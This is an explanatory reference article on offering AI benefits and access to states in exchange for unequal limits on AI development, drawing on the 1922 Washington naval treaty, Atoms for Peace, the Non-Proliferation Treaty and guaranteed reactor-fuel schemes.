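# Offering AI benefits and access in exchange for limits on AI development

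## Why unequal limits on AI come with offers attached

Agreements to limit a dangerous technology rarely bind every state equally. Asymmetric restraint means limits that leave some states with more of a technology, or more freedom to develop it, than others. The favored states often offer the others a side payment, something of value that brings a party into an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Limits on artificial intelligence would very probably be unequal because a few states lead the field, so many proposals would offer chips, access to strong models, technology transfer or a share in a common facility to the states that give up more. A large enough offer can compensate for that loss. But a state may also object to being ranked below others, and it is much less clear that chips or money can make up for that.

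### The naval treaty of 1922

Negotiators of the Washington naval treaty faced both objections. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and fix the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. According to 1914-1918-online, that ratio anchored the rest of the bargaining. The signed treaty, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, exactly three-fifths as much. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

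Japan's navy had wanted more than 60 percent. In June 1921 one of its committees resolved that Japan needed a fleet at least 70 percent the size of America's, the political scientist Inhwan Oh recounts in *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (2025). The navy's planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defender's. The American fleet would be about 43 percent larger than Japan's at a 70 percent ratio and 67 percent larger at 60 percent, so by the navy's reckoning Japan could defend itself only at the higher ratio.

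Japan received two things that softened this. First, it kept the Mutsu, a new 33,800-ton battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped. Schoolchildren's donations had paid for much of the ship, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), and the Japanese delegates argued that scrapping it would hurt public morale too badly. In the resulting compromise, the Americans could finish two more battleships and the British could build two new ones, while older ships were scrapped. Second, Japan got Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The freeze covered Hong Kong and the American islands in the Pacific, except Hawaii and those near the American coast, Alaska and the Panama Canal. It also applied to Japan in Formosa, the Kuriles and several other island groups.

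The freeze helped Japan a great deal, and the United States gave up little by agreeing to it. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that Hughes believed Congress would never pay for big bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. Without such bases, the larger American fleet could not easily fight in Japan's home waters. Japan came out of the conference dominant in the western Pacific. It is less certain that the Mutsu was also offered in exchange for Japan's agreement. A Press Association wire report of December 1921, *The Naval Ratio*, described Japan's acceptance of the ratio as unconditional and its request for the ship as an earnest plea.

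Twelve years later, in December 1934, Japan gave notice under Article XXIII that it was leaving the treaty, which ended it for all the powers at the end of 1936. In the accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Hirosi Saito said his government wanted the "discontinuance of the ratio system" and a new agreement that would be "just, fair and adequate". Japan was asking for parity, a common upper limit for all three navies. It did not ask for another concession like the battleship Mutsu, and by ending the treaty it also released the Americans from the freeze on fortifications. The Americans objected, in a statement reprinted in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), that Japan's position rested on equality of armament when the right principle was equality of security. They could say with some justice that a smaller Japanese fleet close to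 home was as safe as a larger American one far away, but this did not answer Japan's complaint about the ratio.

### Who would give up what

A limit on AI would first affect frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Few states have companies that build them. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), these states were chiefly the United States and China in January 2025, while companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up.

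If every state agreed to stop training models beyond some level, the same rule would affect them differently. The two leaders would give up further progress but keep their lead, along with the chips, engineers and companies that go with it. The states behind them would give up the chance to catch up, which is roughly what Japan gave up in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Most other states would lose nothing they have now, but they would accept that the systems they may come to depend on will be foreign. Stricter proposals would make the inequality explicit by letting some states continue and barring the others. Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took that form, offering civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and Chips for Peace proposes something similar for AI.

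Most states have also had little part in writing the rules so far. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only G7 members, with 9 percent of the world's population, had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

### What the leading states could offer

Dennis and colleagues use the term "benefit sharing" for efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The term covers more than side payments, since a state can share benefits without asking for anything in return. They group the ways of sharing benefits into three channels.

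One offer is to share the resources used to make AI: data, trained people, knowledge of training methods, and above all compute, the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers need to train and run models. Each of these is of limited use without the others. For example, a country with good data but no compute cannot train much.

Another option is to share access to finished systems. A provider can keep the model on its own machines and let people use it through an application or a paid programming interface. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run.

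The remaining channel is money, from company profits or from taxes. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, companies would pledge to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also raise their aid budgets, or set up a common fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. Money is the most flexible of the three channels because recipients can spend it on things other than AI.

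Providers can take back some AI benefits much more easily than others. Nobody can recall published weights. Chips stay where they are after delivery, though they age, and the next shipment may not come. A provider can cut off access through a programming interface within hours. To a state considering giving up its own development, the risk of losing access may matter more than the size of the offer. This is why some proposals include an access guarantee, a promise that a state can keep using a technology it does not control.

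Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing AI's benefits in the debate: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms), and geopolitical advantage, which includes cooperation on AI safety. Offers meant to secure limits on AI fall under the third motive. A leading state could make access conditional on joining a safety agreement. It could also promise states that stay out of the race a share of the gains, so that they give up less by not competing. In some models of AI competition, this second offer backfires because shared technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard and draws in a laggard that would otherwise have stayed out.

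The motives also conflict. A state that wants self-determination wants to need the provider less, but a provider that offers benefits in exchange for restraint wants the recipient to have something to lose. Dennis and colleagues note that the same effect can look bad to people with one motive and good to people with the other.

Five objections have been raised to benefit sharing in general, and each applies somewhat differently when the benefits are offered in exchange for limits on AI development.

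Sharing may be redundant, because markets spread AI anyway. Leading chatbots are already sold in most countries. Moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month in late 2024, which was 9 percent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia, and prices were falling fast. This is a serious problem for using AI access as a side payment. A recipient compares the offer with what it can get if it refuses, and an offer of something it can buy next year at half the price will not persuade it to accept much restraint.

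Sharing may be very hard to achieve, because providers have to bear real costs and nobody can force them to share. Governments have a poor record on foreign aid. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 percent of national income. A recipient therefore has good reason to ask for a credible commitment, meaning a promise it can expect the provider to keep even when that becomes costly.

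Sharing AI may increase risk by spreading dangerous capabilities and bringing more developers into the race. This is a serious problem for a bargain meant to improve safety, because the most attractive offers (chips, weights and training methods) are the ones that help a recipient build what it has promised not to build.

Geopolitical rivalry may hinder the sharing of AI benefits and access, as it already had when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. If so, benefits and access will be hardest to offer when limits are most needed.

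Sharing may also become a means of coercion. If a recipient builds its public services on a foreign model, the provider could threaten to switch the model off unless the recipient changes some unrelated policy. A provider could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Dennis and colleagues add that a broken promise can leave a country more vulnerable than no promise would have, because the country has planned around the benefit.

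It may also be wrong to attach conditions to AI's benefits at all. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI, on grounds that range from human rights to the fact that knowledge is a collective inheritance. If this is right, a state that receives AI's benefits only in return for restraint is giving something up for what it was already owed. The paper treats this claim as separate from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, though it holds that such a right probably exists too. The distinction matters because a state could receive every material benefit and still have no vote.

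### Rank as something states want

In *Ascending Order* (2022), the international relations scholar Rohan Mukherjee explains when such a state will object, using what he calls Institutional Status Theory. According to the theory, rising powers want wealth and security, but they also want the club of great powers that manages the international order to recognise them as equals. They will sometimes give up ships or money for that recognition. Here, the standing they seek means a state's recognised rank and its right to equal treatment when states make rules.

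In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), Mukherjee says that whether a rising power cooperates with an institution depends on the institution's openness and procedural fairness. Openness is how easily a newcomer can become one of the institution's leaders. The UN Security Council is closed because no new state can acquire a permanent veto, while the International Monetary Fund is more open because votes follow economic weight. An institution is procedurally fair if its procedures don't favor the great powers over the rising power. The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote, so it is procedurally fairer than the Security Council.

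The theory predicts that a rising power will cooperate with an institution that is both open and fair, even if doing so leaves it materially worse off, and will try to undermine one that is neither. It will press for wider criteria for leadership if the institution is fair but closed, and try to have the rules rewritten if it is open but biased.

Mukherjee argues that Japan accepted tighter limits on its shipbuilding in the naval treaty, even though the American threat in the Pacific was growing, so that it could sit with the Americans and the British as one of the "Big Three". The United States then passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which barred Japanese immigrants. *Japan and the Washington System in the Interwar Period* (2022), the book's chapter on the case, treats the act as the turning point that convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never accept Japan as an equal.

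In November 1934 Japan's ambassador in London, Tsuneo Matsudaira, told an American negotiator that Japanese hostility to the naval ratio really came from resentment of the Immigration Act. President Franklin Roosevelt wrote that the constant references to the act were "nothing more or less than a smoke screen". The rival view is that governments want ships, money and territory, and talk of honour to get them.

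Japan might have signed the naval limits agreed at the Washington Conference of 1921-22 for financial reasons alone. Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, who led Japan's delegation, said that Japan was struggling to pay for its own building programme, could not match an American one, and could borrow only from the United States. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also saw that mutual limits would shrink the American fleet. Oh reports that armaments fell from 47.8 percent of Japanese government spending in 1920 to 28.4 percent in 1930.

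Oh's main objection to Mukherjee is about timing. Japan was publicly humiliated in 1919, when the Western powers rejected its proposal for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations covenant, but it signed the naval treaty anyway. After the 1924 act, it attended the Geneva naval conference in 1927 and signed another treaty in London in 1930, and a crowd at Tokyo station cheered the returning negotiators. The break came after the depression of 1930–31, which discredited the politicians who had favored restraint. Naval officers murdered the prime minister in May 1932, and the navy minister forced out the moderate admirals in 1933 and 1934. Oh still treats rank as a real motive. In his account, Japan's leaders accepted limits on their ships in exchange for rank throughout the 1920s, and what changed was who governed and how they thought a great power should behave.

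That seems the better reading of the chronology, and it makes Roosevelt partly right. A ten-year-old grievance does not by itself explain a decision made in 1934. But a purely material account does not easily explain it either, because Japan gave up the freeze on American bases, the most valuable thing it had received, to get rid of the ratio. That account could still hold if Japan expected Congress to keep refusing money for the bases anyway, but the record does not settle the question.

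Mukherjee's theory covers fewer cases than its use for AI might suggest. His historical cases are rising powers (the nineteenth-century United States, Japan and India) in dealings over war and weapons. A small state with no hope of becoming a great power may care much more about its electricity supply than about status. Mukherjee also concedes that great-power status carries less prestige when more states have it, which gives the great powers a reason to keep others out.

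### When would a state accept?

A government that wants a better offer and a government that feels insulted both have reason to speak of insult, so officials' statements about honour can't show which of the two views is right. The views differ on what happens when the offer grows. The arithmetic below is this reference's own illustration and uses invented numbers.

Suppose that a limit costs a state 100, compared with what it could have by refusing. The limit also makes the world safer, which is worth 40 to the state. Its leaders feel a loss of standing of 30 + *kp*, where *p* is the payment. The 30 comes with the lower category, whatever the state receives. The number *k* is the further loss of standing for each unit of payment, because to accept money for a lower rank can look like selling one's rank. The state accepts if

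*p* + 40 − 100 − (30 + *kp*) ≥ 0, which is the same as *p*(1 − *k*) ≥ 90.

If *k* is 0, a payment of 90 is enough. If *k* is 0.5, half of every payment only offsets the offence it causes, so the state needs 180. If *k* is 0.9, it needs 900. If *k* is 1 or more, no payment is enough, and above 1 a bigger offer makes matters worse. On Roosevelt's view, the state loses no real standing, so the 30 and the *k* are both bluff and the true price is 60.

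Providers have options besides raising *p*. If a seat among the rule-makers removed the fixed 30 and left *k* at 0.5, the required *p* would fall from 180 to 120. The way the offer is made may also affect *k*. In 1921, the Japanese delegates reported home with appreciation that the Americans had taken care "not to hurt our feelings or honor". Doubt about the provider raises the required *p*. Suppose the leaders think the payment has only a probability *q* of arriving, while the embarrassment of having agreed to take it is certain. The condition becomes *p*(*q* − *k*) ≥ 90, so with *q* at 0.8 and *k* at 0.5, the required *p* rises from 180 to 300.

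Using a single *k* for a whole country is a large simplification, as the naval case shows. Tomosaburo Kato thought that signing would improve Japan's international position. His subordinate, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato, thought the American proposal was outrageous and came to treat the ratio as a question of national prestige. What Japan received for accepting the ratio did not change between 1922 and 1934, but by then Kanji Kato's allies had taken over the navy.

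### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to eight bargains, three from outside AI and five from within it. The answers for the naval treaty are short.

1. What did the agreement limit, and for whom? It limited capital ships and aircraft carriers, with Japan at three-fifths of the American and British tonnage.
2. What did the other side offer? Japan kept the Mutsu, and the Americans and British accepted the freeze on Pacific bases.
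3. Who could withdraw the offer? Nobody could easily take back the ship, which was already in Japan's hands. The freeze lasted as long as the treaty, and a power that wanted to end the treaty had to give two years' notice.
4. Who made the decisions? The three largest naval powers settled the main ratio among themselves, with Japan in the room, though Hughes had named the figure first.
5. How did the recipient respond? Japan signed, stayed for twelve years and then left over the ratio.

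## Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1922 the naval powers offered Japan a ship and a promise about bases, whereas the nuclear powers later offered access to nuclear technology itself. Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons would get help with reactors and nuclear medicine, and the countries that kept their weapons promised to negotiate about giving them up too. The bargain goes back to the Atoms for Peace speech, though governments later set up something quite different from what the speech proposed.

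### The pool that Eisenhower proposed

By the end of 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested nuclear weapons. In *Atoms for Peace*, his address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments hand over part of their uranium and fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the stock and find uses for it in farming, medicine and electricity generation, especially in countries short of power.

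Eisenhower also meant the pool as arms control. Uranium in the agency's vaults could not go into a warhead, and neither side would need inspectors on the other's territory to confirm that it had contributed. Eisenhower noted in his diary two days later that the United States had so much more material than the Soviet Union that it could contribute two or three times as much and still improve its relative position.

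The Soviet government wanted a ban on using nuclear weapons before it discussed any pool. Little came of the pool, but the agency went ahead. Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it began work the following year. Members could deposit nuclear material with it, but those with uranium to spare preferred to deal directly with their customers. Congress had rewritten the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow such deals. Under section 123, the United States signed agreements with many governments, offering fuel, training for scientists, and small research reactors, which are used for experiments rather than to generate electricity. The Soviet Union, Canada, Britain and France made deals of their own.

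Two-country deals were worse for the recipients than the pool would have been. The supplier decided what each recipient got and could stop supplying it, whereas an agency in which the recipients had votes would have allocated the pool's common stock.

The IAEA had two jobs that were in tension. Its founding members wanted it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity", and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help served no military purpose. Nephew and Bowen (2025) point out in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, that promotion comes first in the statute's list of functions and that the statute as a whole gives more weight to use than to control.

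### Who gives up what

France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow both worried about how many more governments would build nuclear weapons. They and other governments negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took force in 1970. It recognises only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other countries can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states.

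Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear state make them. This restricts them little, since hardly any government wants to give its nuclear weapons away. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make, acquire or seek help in making such weapons. This is the larger sacrifice, especially for countries such as Sweden and West Germany, which could probably have built them. Countries without the scientific expertise to do so gave up no option they could have used.

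Under Article III, non-nuclear states accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Every party also promises not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept inspections.

Safeguards work much like a bank audit. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, and records every movement. Inspectors visit, compare the records with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras behind. They look for missing material in amounts large enough to make a bomb, which the IAEA sets at eight kilograms for plutonium.

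An audit of declared material misses whatever a state doesn't declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had been secretly working on enrichment, which raises the share of fissile uranium until it can fuel a reactor or, at higher levels, a bomb. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, first published in 2017, Miller (2022) judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and by 1992 the IAEA thought it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Nephew and Bowen are right that no state has developed nuclear weapons while a member, but Iraq and North Korea came close.

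The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which requires participating states to report far more and open more places to inspectors. The protocol is voluntary, but 141 states had one in force by March 2023.

Article IV sets out the benefits offered in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. It affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith toward an end to the arms race "at an early date" and toward nuclear disarmament.

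### Why the promises are harder to enforce than the ban

The ban is backed by defined quantities of nuclear material, inspections and a procedure for reporting violations. If the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report that state to the UN Security Council, where the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

Article IV specifies no quantity, price, date or supplier, so a state that is refused a reactor has no claim against any particular government. Since the 1970s, the main exporters have also set the rules of the trade among themselves through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Nephew and Bowen report a strong sense among non-nuclear states that a "cartel" governs their access, and call this view arguably justified.

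Suppliers came to regret that Article IV leaves recipients free to enrich uranium and to reprocess used reactor fuel, which means extracting plutonium from it. A state can come very close to having bomb material this way without breaking any rule. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that didn't already have it, but the suppliers couldn't agree on the scope. Some states refused any new restriction until Israel joined the treaty, and others objected that the United States and its partners were already applying the bargain unfairly. Another attempt to close the gap was to guarantee fuel to states that forgo enrichment. Plans that copy the bargain for AI start with an even vaguer line between what is allowed and what is banned because, as Sophia Hatz and her co-author note, AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade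 material.

Article VI, on disarmament, is weaker still, because it only requires states to negotiate in good faith and nobody inspects whether they do. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must also bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but its advisory opinions are not binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear devices, sued the nuclear-armed states. The court dismissed the case against Britain in 2016 by its president's casting vote. Half the judges, including the president, thought the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed.

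The non-nuclear states also cannot rewrite the terms on their own, because an amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states. They had strong leverage once, in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to renew it. The members extended it indefinitely in return for political commitments on disarmament and the Middle East, so the non-nuclear states no longer had a renewal to withhold.

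### CIRUS and the Indian test of 1974

A reactor near Bombay is the best-known case of shared technology helping a recipient build the nuclear weapons it was meant to do without.

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, called CIRUS. The United States supplied the heavy water, which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium. India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not yet exist, and Canada accepted this promise without requiring inspections. Reactors of this type produce plutonium well suited to bombs, and India built its own plant to extract it.

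In 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used material from Canadian reactors in an explosion. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements around a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974 India set off a device in the Rajasthan desert with plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label had some basis at the time, since the American government had spent years studying nuclear blasts for digging canals and harbours, and Article V of the NPT promises non-nuclear states the benefits of such explosions. India had not signed the NPT. It had promised Canada that its use would be peaceful, but the two countries had never agreed on what "peaceful" meant.

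Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, and the leading exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They could refuse India new equipment, but they could not take back the plutonium or the trained engineers. India ran CIRUS until 2010.

### Did sharing spread the bomb more widely?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is a statistical analysis of more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially when they also faced security threats. It also includes short case studies of India and Pakistan.

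Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear help makes a bomb easier to build later. A government may have no military plans when it accepts a reactor and sends its physicists abroad to study. If a dangerous rival appears ten years later, the government already has the trained people and some of the equipment. His evidence suggests that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raises the odds of proliferation.

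This result calls for caution partly because countries rarely start pursuing nuclear weapons. Miller's table lists 17 countries that pursued them between 1954 and 2009. Assuming about 140 independent states in an average year, that is roughly one start per 460 country-years, or about 0.2 percent a year. If cooperation doubled the risk, it would still be under half a percent a year, and coding a few cases differently could change the estimate a lot.

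The other caution is that suppliers choose whom to help. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that governments share nuclear technology to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a powerful enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb, and a government that already wants one may seek civilian help as a first step. Both patterns would make cooperation look more dangerous than it is, while helping allies under American protection would make it look less dangerous than it is.

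*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), by Bluth, Kroenig and two colleagues, criticized Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it. In an earlier book, Matthew Kroenig had focused on a narrower category of help that he called sensitive assistance, meaning help with bomb design, weapons-grade material or plants that can make such material. He found that states receiving it were more likely to get the bomb.

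In a 2014 article, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own technical cooperation programme, which helps members with work ranging from crop breeding to uranium processing. According to Miller's review of this literature, they found that states receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That finding is awkward for the bargain because the same agency provides both the help and the inspectors.

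Miller makes the main case on the other side. He finds that countries with a nuclear energy programme, meaning a power reactor in operation or under construction, were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with power reactors were not significantly more likely to succeed. Twenty-eight countries had finished or unfinished power reactors and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 that pursued one, only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started building a power reactor first. Only Argentina had one running by then, and scholars dispute whether the country ever wanted a weapon.

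Miller gives two reasons. First, power reactors attract attention, since they involve foreign suppliers, visible sites and usually inspectors. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to get one, but Iraq was secretly moving toward enrichment. Second, reactors make sanctions more painful. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most had to import them.

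The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because Fuhrmann counts agreements, many of them for research and training, while Miller counts power stations. The plutonium for India's test came from a research reactor, which Miller's definition leaves out, although India had also begun building power reactors by then. Iran used fuel irradiated in its American-supplied research reactor for secret plutonium experiments between 1988 and 1992, as Fuhrmann wrote in a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations. Small reactors, fuel-cycle plants and expertise seem to be the risky part of the offer, while large power stations under inspection seem fairly safe. But as Miller suggests, a government set on a bomb may avoid power reactors because they draw inspectors. If so, the lack of a link between power reactors and proliferation is weak evidence about how reactors affect a country that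 hasn't decided whether to build a bomb.

### The supplier's leverage, and how it fades

American officials understood early that nuclear exports would give them leverage over their customers. A 1957 National Security Council report argued that American leadership in the nuclear field would help win acceptance of safeguards, and a 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the benefits of nuclear trade.

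In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all arranged to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology, and each said it was for generating electricity. By Miller's account, American pressure stopped each deal, limited it, or tightened its safeguards.

It also made the promise of supply less reliable. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to any country that did not accept safeguards on all its facilities, including those it had built itself. India had a long-term American contract, signed in 1963, for fuel for its Tarapur power station. The new law overrode that contract, and France eventually took over as supplier. A government deciding whether to depend on foreign reactors could reasonably conclude that the terms might change after it had built them.

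This kind of leverage requires a supplier that customers can't easily replace. Matthew Bunn (2017), in *Nonproliferation, nuclear security, and the U.S. role in nuclear energy markets*, credits America's former market lead with helping to bring states into the NPT, though he adds that it was often less important than sanctions and threats to abandon allies. The United States has since lost that lead. Nephew and Bowen note that the only two American reactors licensed and completed since the 1970s took more than double their planned budget and schedule, while Russian and Chinese state companies can offer a reactor and generous loans in a single negotiation. Since 2009 the United States has made the Additional Protocol a condition of its new agreements, but only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have also renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE reserved the right to reconsider if neighbours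 won recognition of the rights it had given up, and Taiwan needed American goodwill against China.

Nephew and Bowen would therefore offer countries more. For example, they suggest that Washington finance up to 85 percent of the cost of a few thousand megawatts of reactor capacity for a country that agrees not to host enrichment or reprocessing. They think such offers work mainly before a country has built enrichment or reprocessing plants, because afterwards it has too much to give up.

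### India and the two classes

India refused the treaty because of objections that no loan would have resolved. In the mid-1960s it had pressed for a treaty under which the nuclear powers would stop making weapons and all other states would renounce them. The final text instead required only states that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to renounce them. This exempted China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964.

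India abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, and has never signed it. It objected that the five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons in return for a vague promise, that only the other states had to accept inspections, and that only the five could carry out even peaceful explosions. India's negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, had complained in 1967 of "atomic apartheid". After India tested again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, defended the tests in a Foreign Affairs article titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

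In Mukherjee's terms the NPT is closed as well as unfair, because a state that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 can never gain nuclear-weapon status under it. His theory therefore predicts India's refusal to sign. But India also had a military reason to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. In 1967 it sent an envoy to Moscow, Washington and London to ask about guarantees against a Chinese nuclear attack, and got none it could rely on. If India had felt safe from China, it might have signed despite the unfair terms.

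Later events do not settle whether rank or security mattered more to India. The ban on nuclear trade badly hurt its power programme for three decades, but India still didn't sign the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted the ban at American urging, and India put its designated civilian reactors under IAEA inspection. It accepted inspections once it could choose which plants they covered, keep its weapons and be treated as a special case. Because the deal gave India recognition and trade and let it keep its weapons, it fits a concern for rank about as well as a concern for security. The deal must have displeased the states that had given up weapons for the same trade.

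### Why almost everyone else joined

The treaty has 191 parties. Electricity cannot explain why most of them joined, since only about two dozen members without nuclear weapons run nuclear power plants. A simpler explanation is that most members gave up very little. In the invented example used earlier, a state lost 100 by accepting a limit, gained 40 in safety and lost 30 to the insult. A state that had no prospect of a bomb might lose only 5 by accepting the limit, so it would come out 5 ahead with no payment. It can dislike the treaty's division of members into two classes and still sign, because it gains from its neighbours' promises. Stephen Herzog, in *The Treaty Meant to Control Nuclear Risks is Under Strain*, similarly argues that most states stay because they are safer inside the treaty than outside it.

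The harder cases were countries that could have built weapons, above all West Germany and Japan. American protection gave them much of the security a bomb would have provided, but they objected that foreign inspectors would enter their plants and not those of their American and British competitors. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open America's own civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. Johnson's offer was useless for catching American cheating, since the United States already had the bomb and could keep its military plants closed, but it spared West Germany and Japan some of the embarrassment of being inspected alone. Both signed the treaty, though each took more than five years to ratify it. The offer required very little of the United States, and it addressed a complaint about unequal treatment that cheaper uranium would not have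 addressed.

### The disarmament promise in 2026

The parties review the treaty roughly every five years. The latest conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the last draft forward, because he saw that it lacked consensus. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the biggest obstacle was a line stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line, but Iran, whose safeguarded facilities American and Israeli forces had attacked, refused to accept it.

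Disarmament did not cause this breakdown or those in 2015 and 2022. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. The drafts show more clearly what happened to the disarmament promise. Although the five nuclear-weapon states were quarrelling about each other's arsenals, they worked together to remove the more specific commitments, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

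The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what delegates cut or weakened between the first draft and the last, including the urgency of disarmament, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, a successor to the expired American-Russian treaty on long-range weapons, and a halt to producing material for bombs. Delegates also dropped the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, which the non-nuclear states conceded in 1995, does not entitle the five nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. The non-nuclear states won one argument, keeping a line on the need for the nuclear powers to ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests.

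Most of the non-nuclear states were apparently willing to tolerate this. A group including Ireland, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa complained afterwards that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility and that the group had expected more from the nuclear powers. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the final draft, which is unsurprising given what had been removed from it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume the other states would keep their side of the treaty regardless.

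In 2017, 122 governments had already voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for every member, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Within the NPT, the 2026 draft contained one modest step toward accountability. It would have required the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss reports on their own arsenals face to face with the other members at the next review conference, in 2031, but the draft was not adopted.

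## Guaranteed reactor fuel for states that give up enrichment

Nuclear suppliers have tried to close the Non-Proliferation Treaty's loophole on enrichment with a narrower trade, in which a state gives up enriching uranium in return for a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel. This is the closest precedent for guaranteed access to foreign AI models, because the state would receive the product without the means of making it.

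### How one plant can make both fuel and bomb material

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons designers want about 90 percent. To raise the share, a plant turns uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, so that the heavier molecules drift outward. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so engineers link a hundred or more into a cascade.

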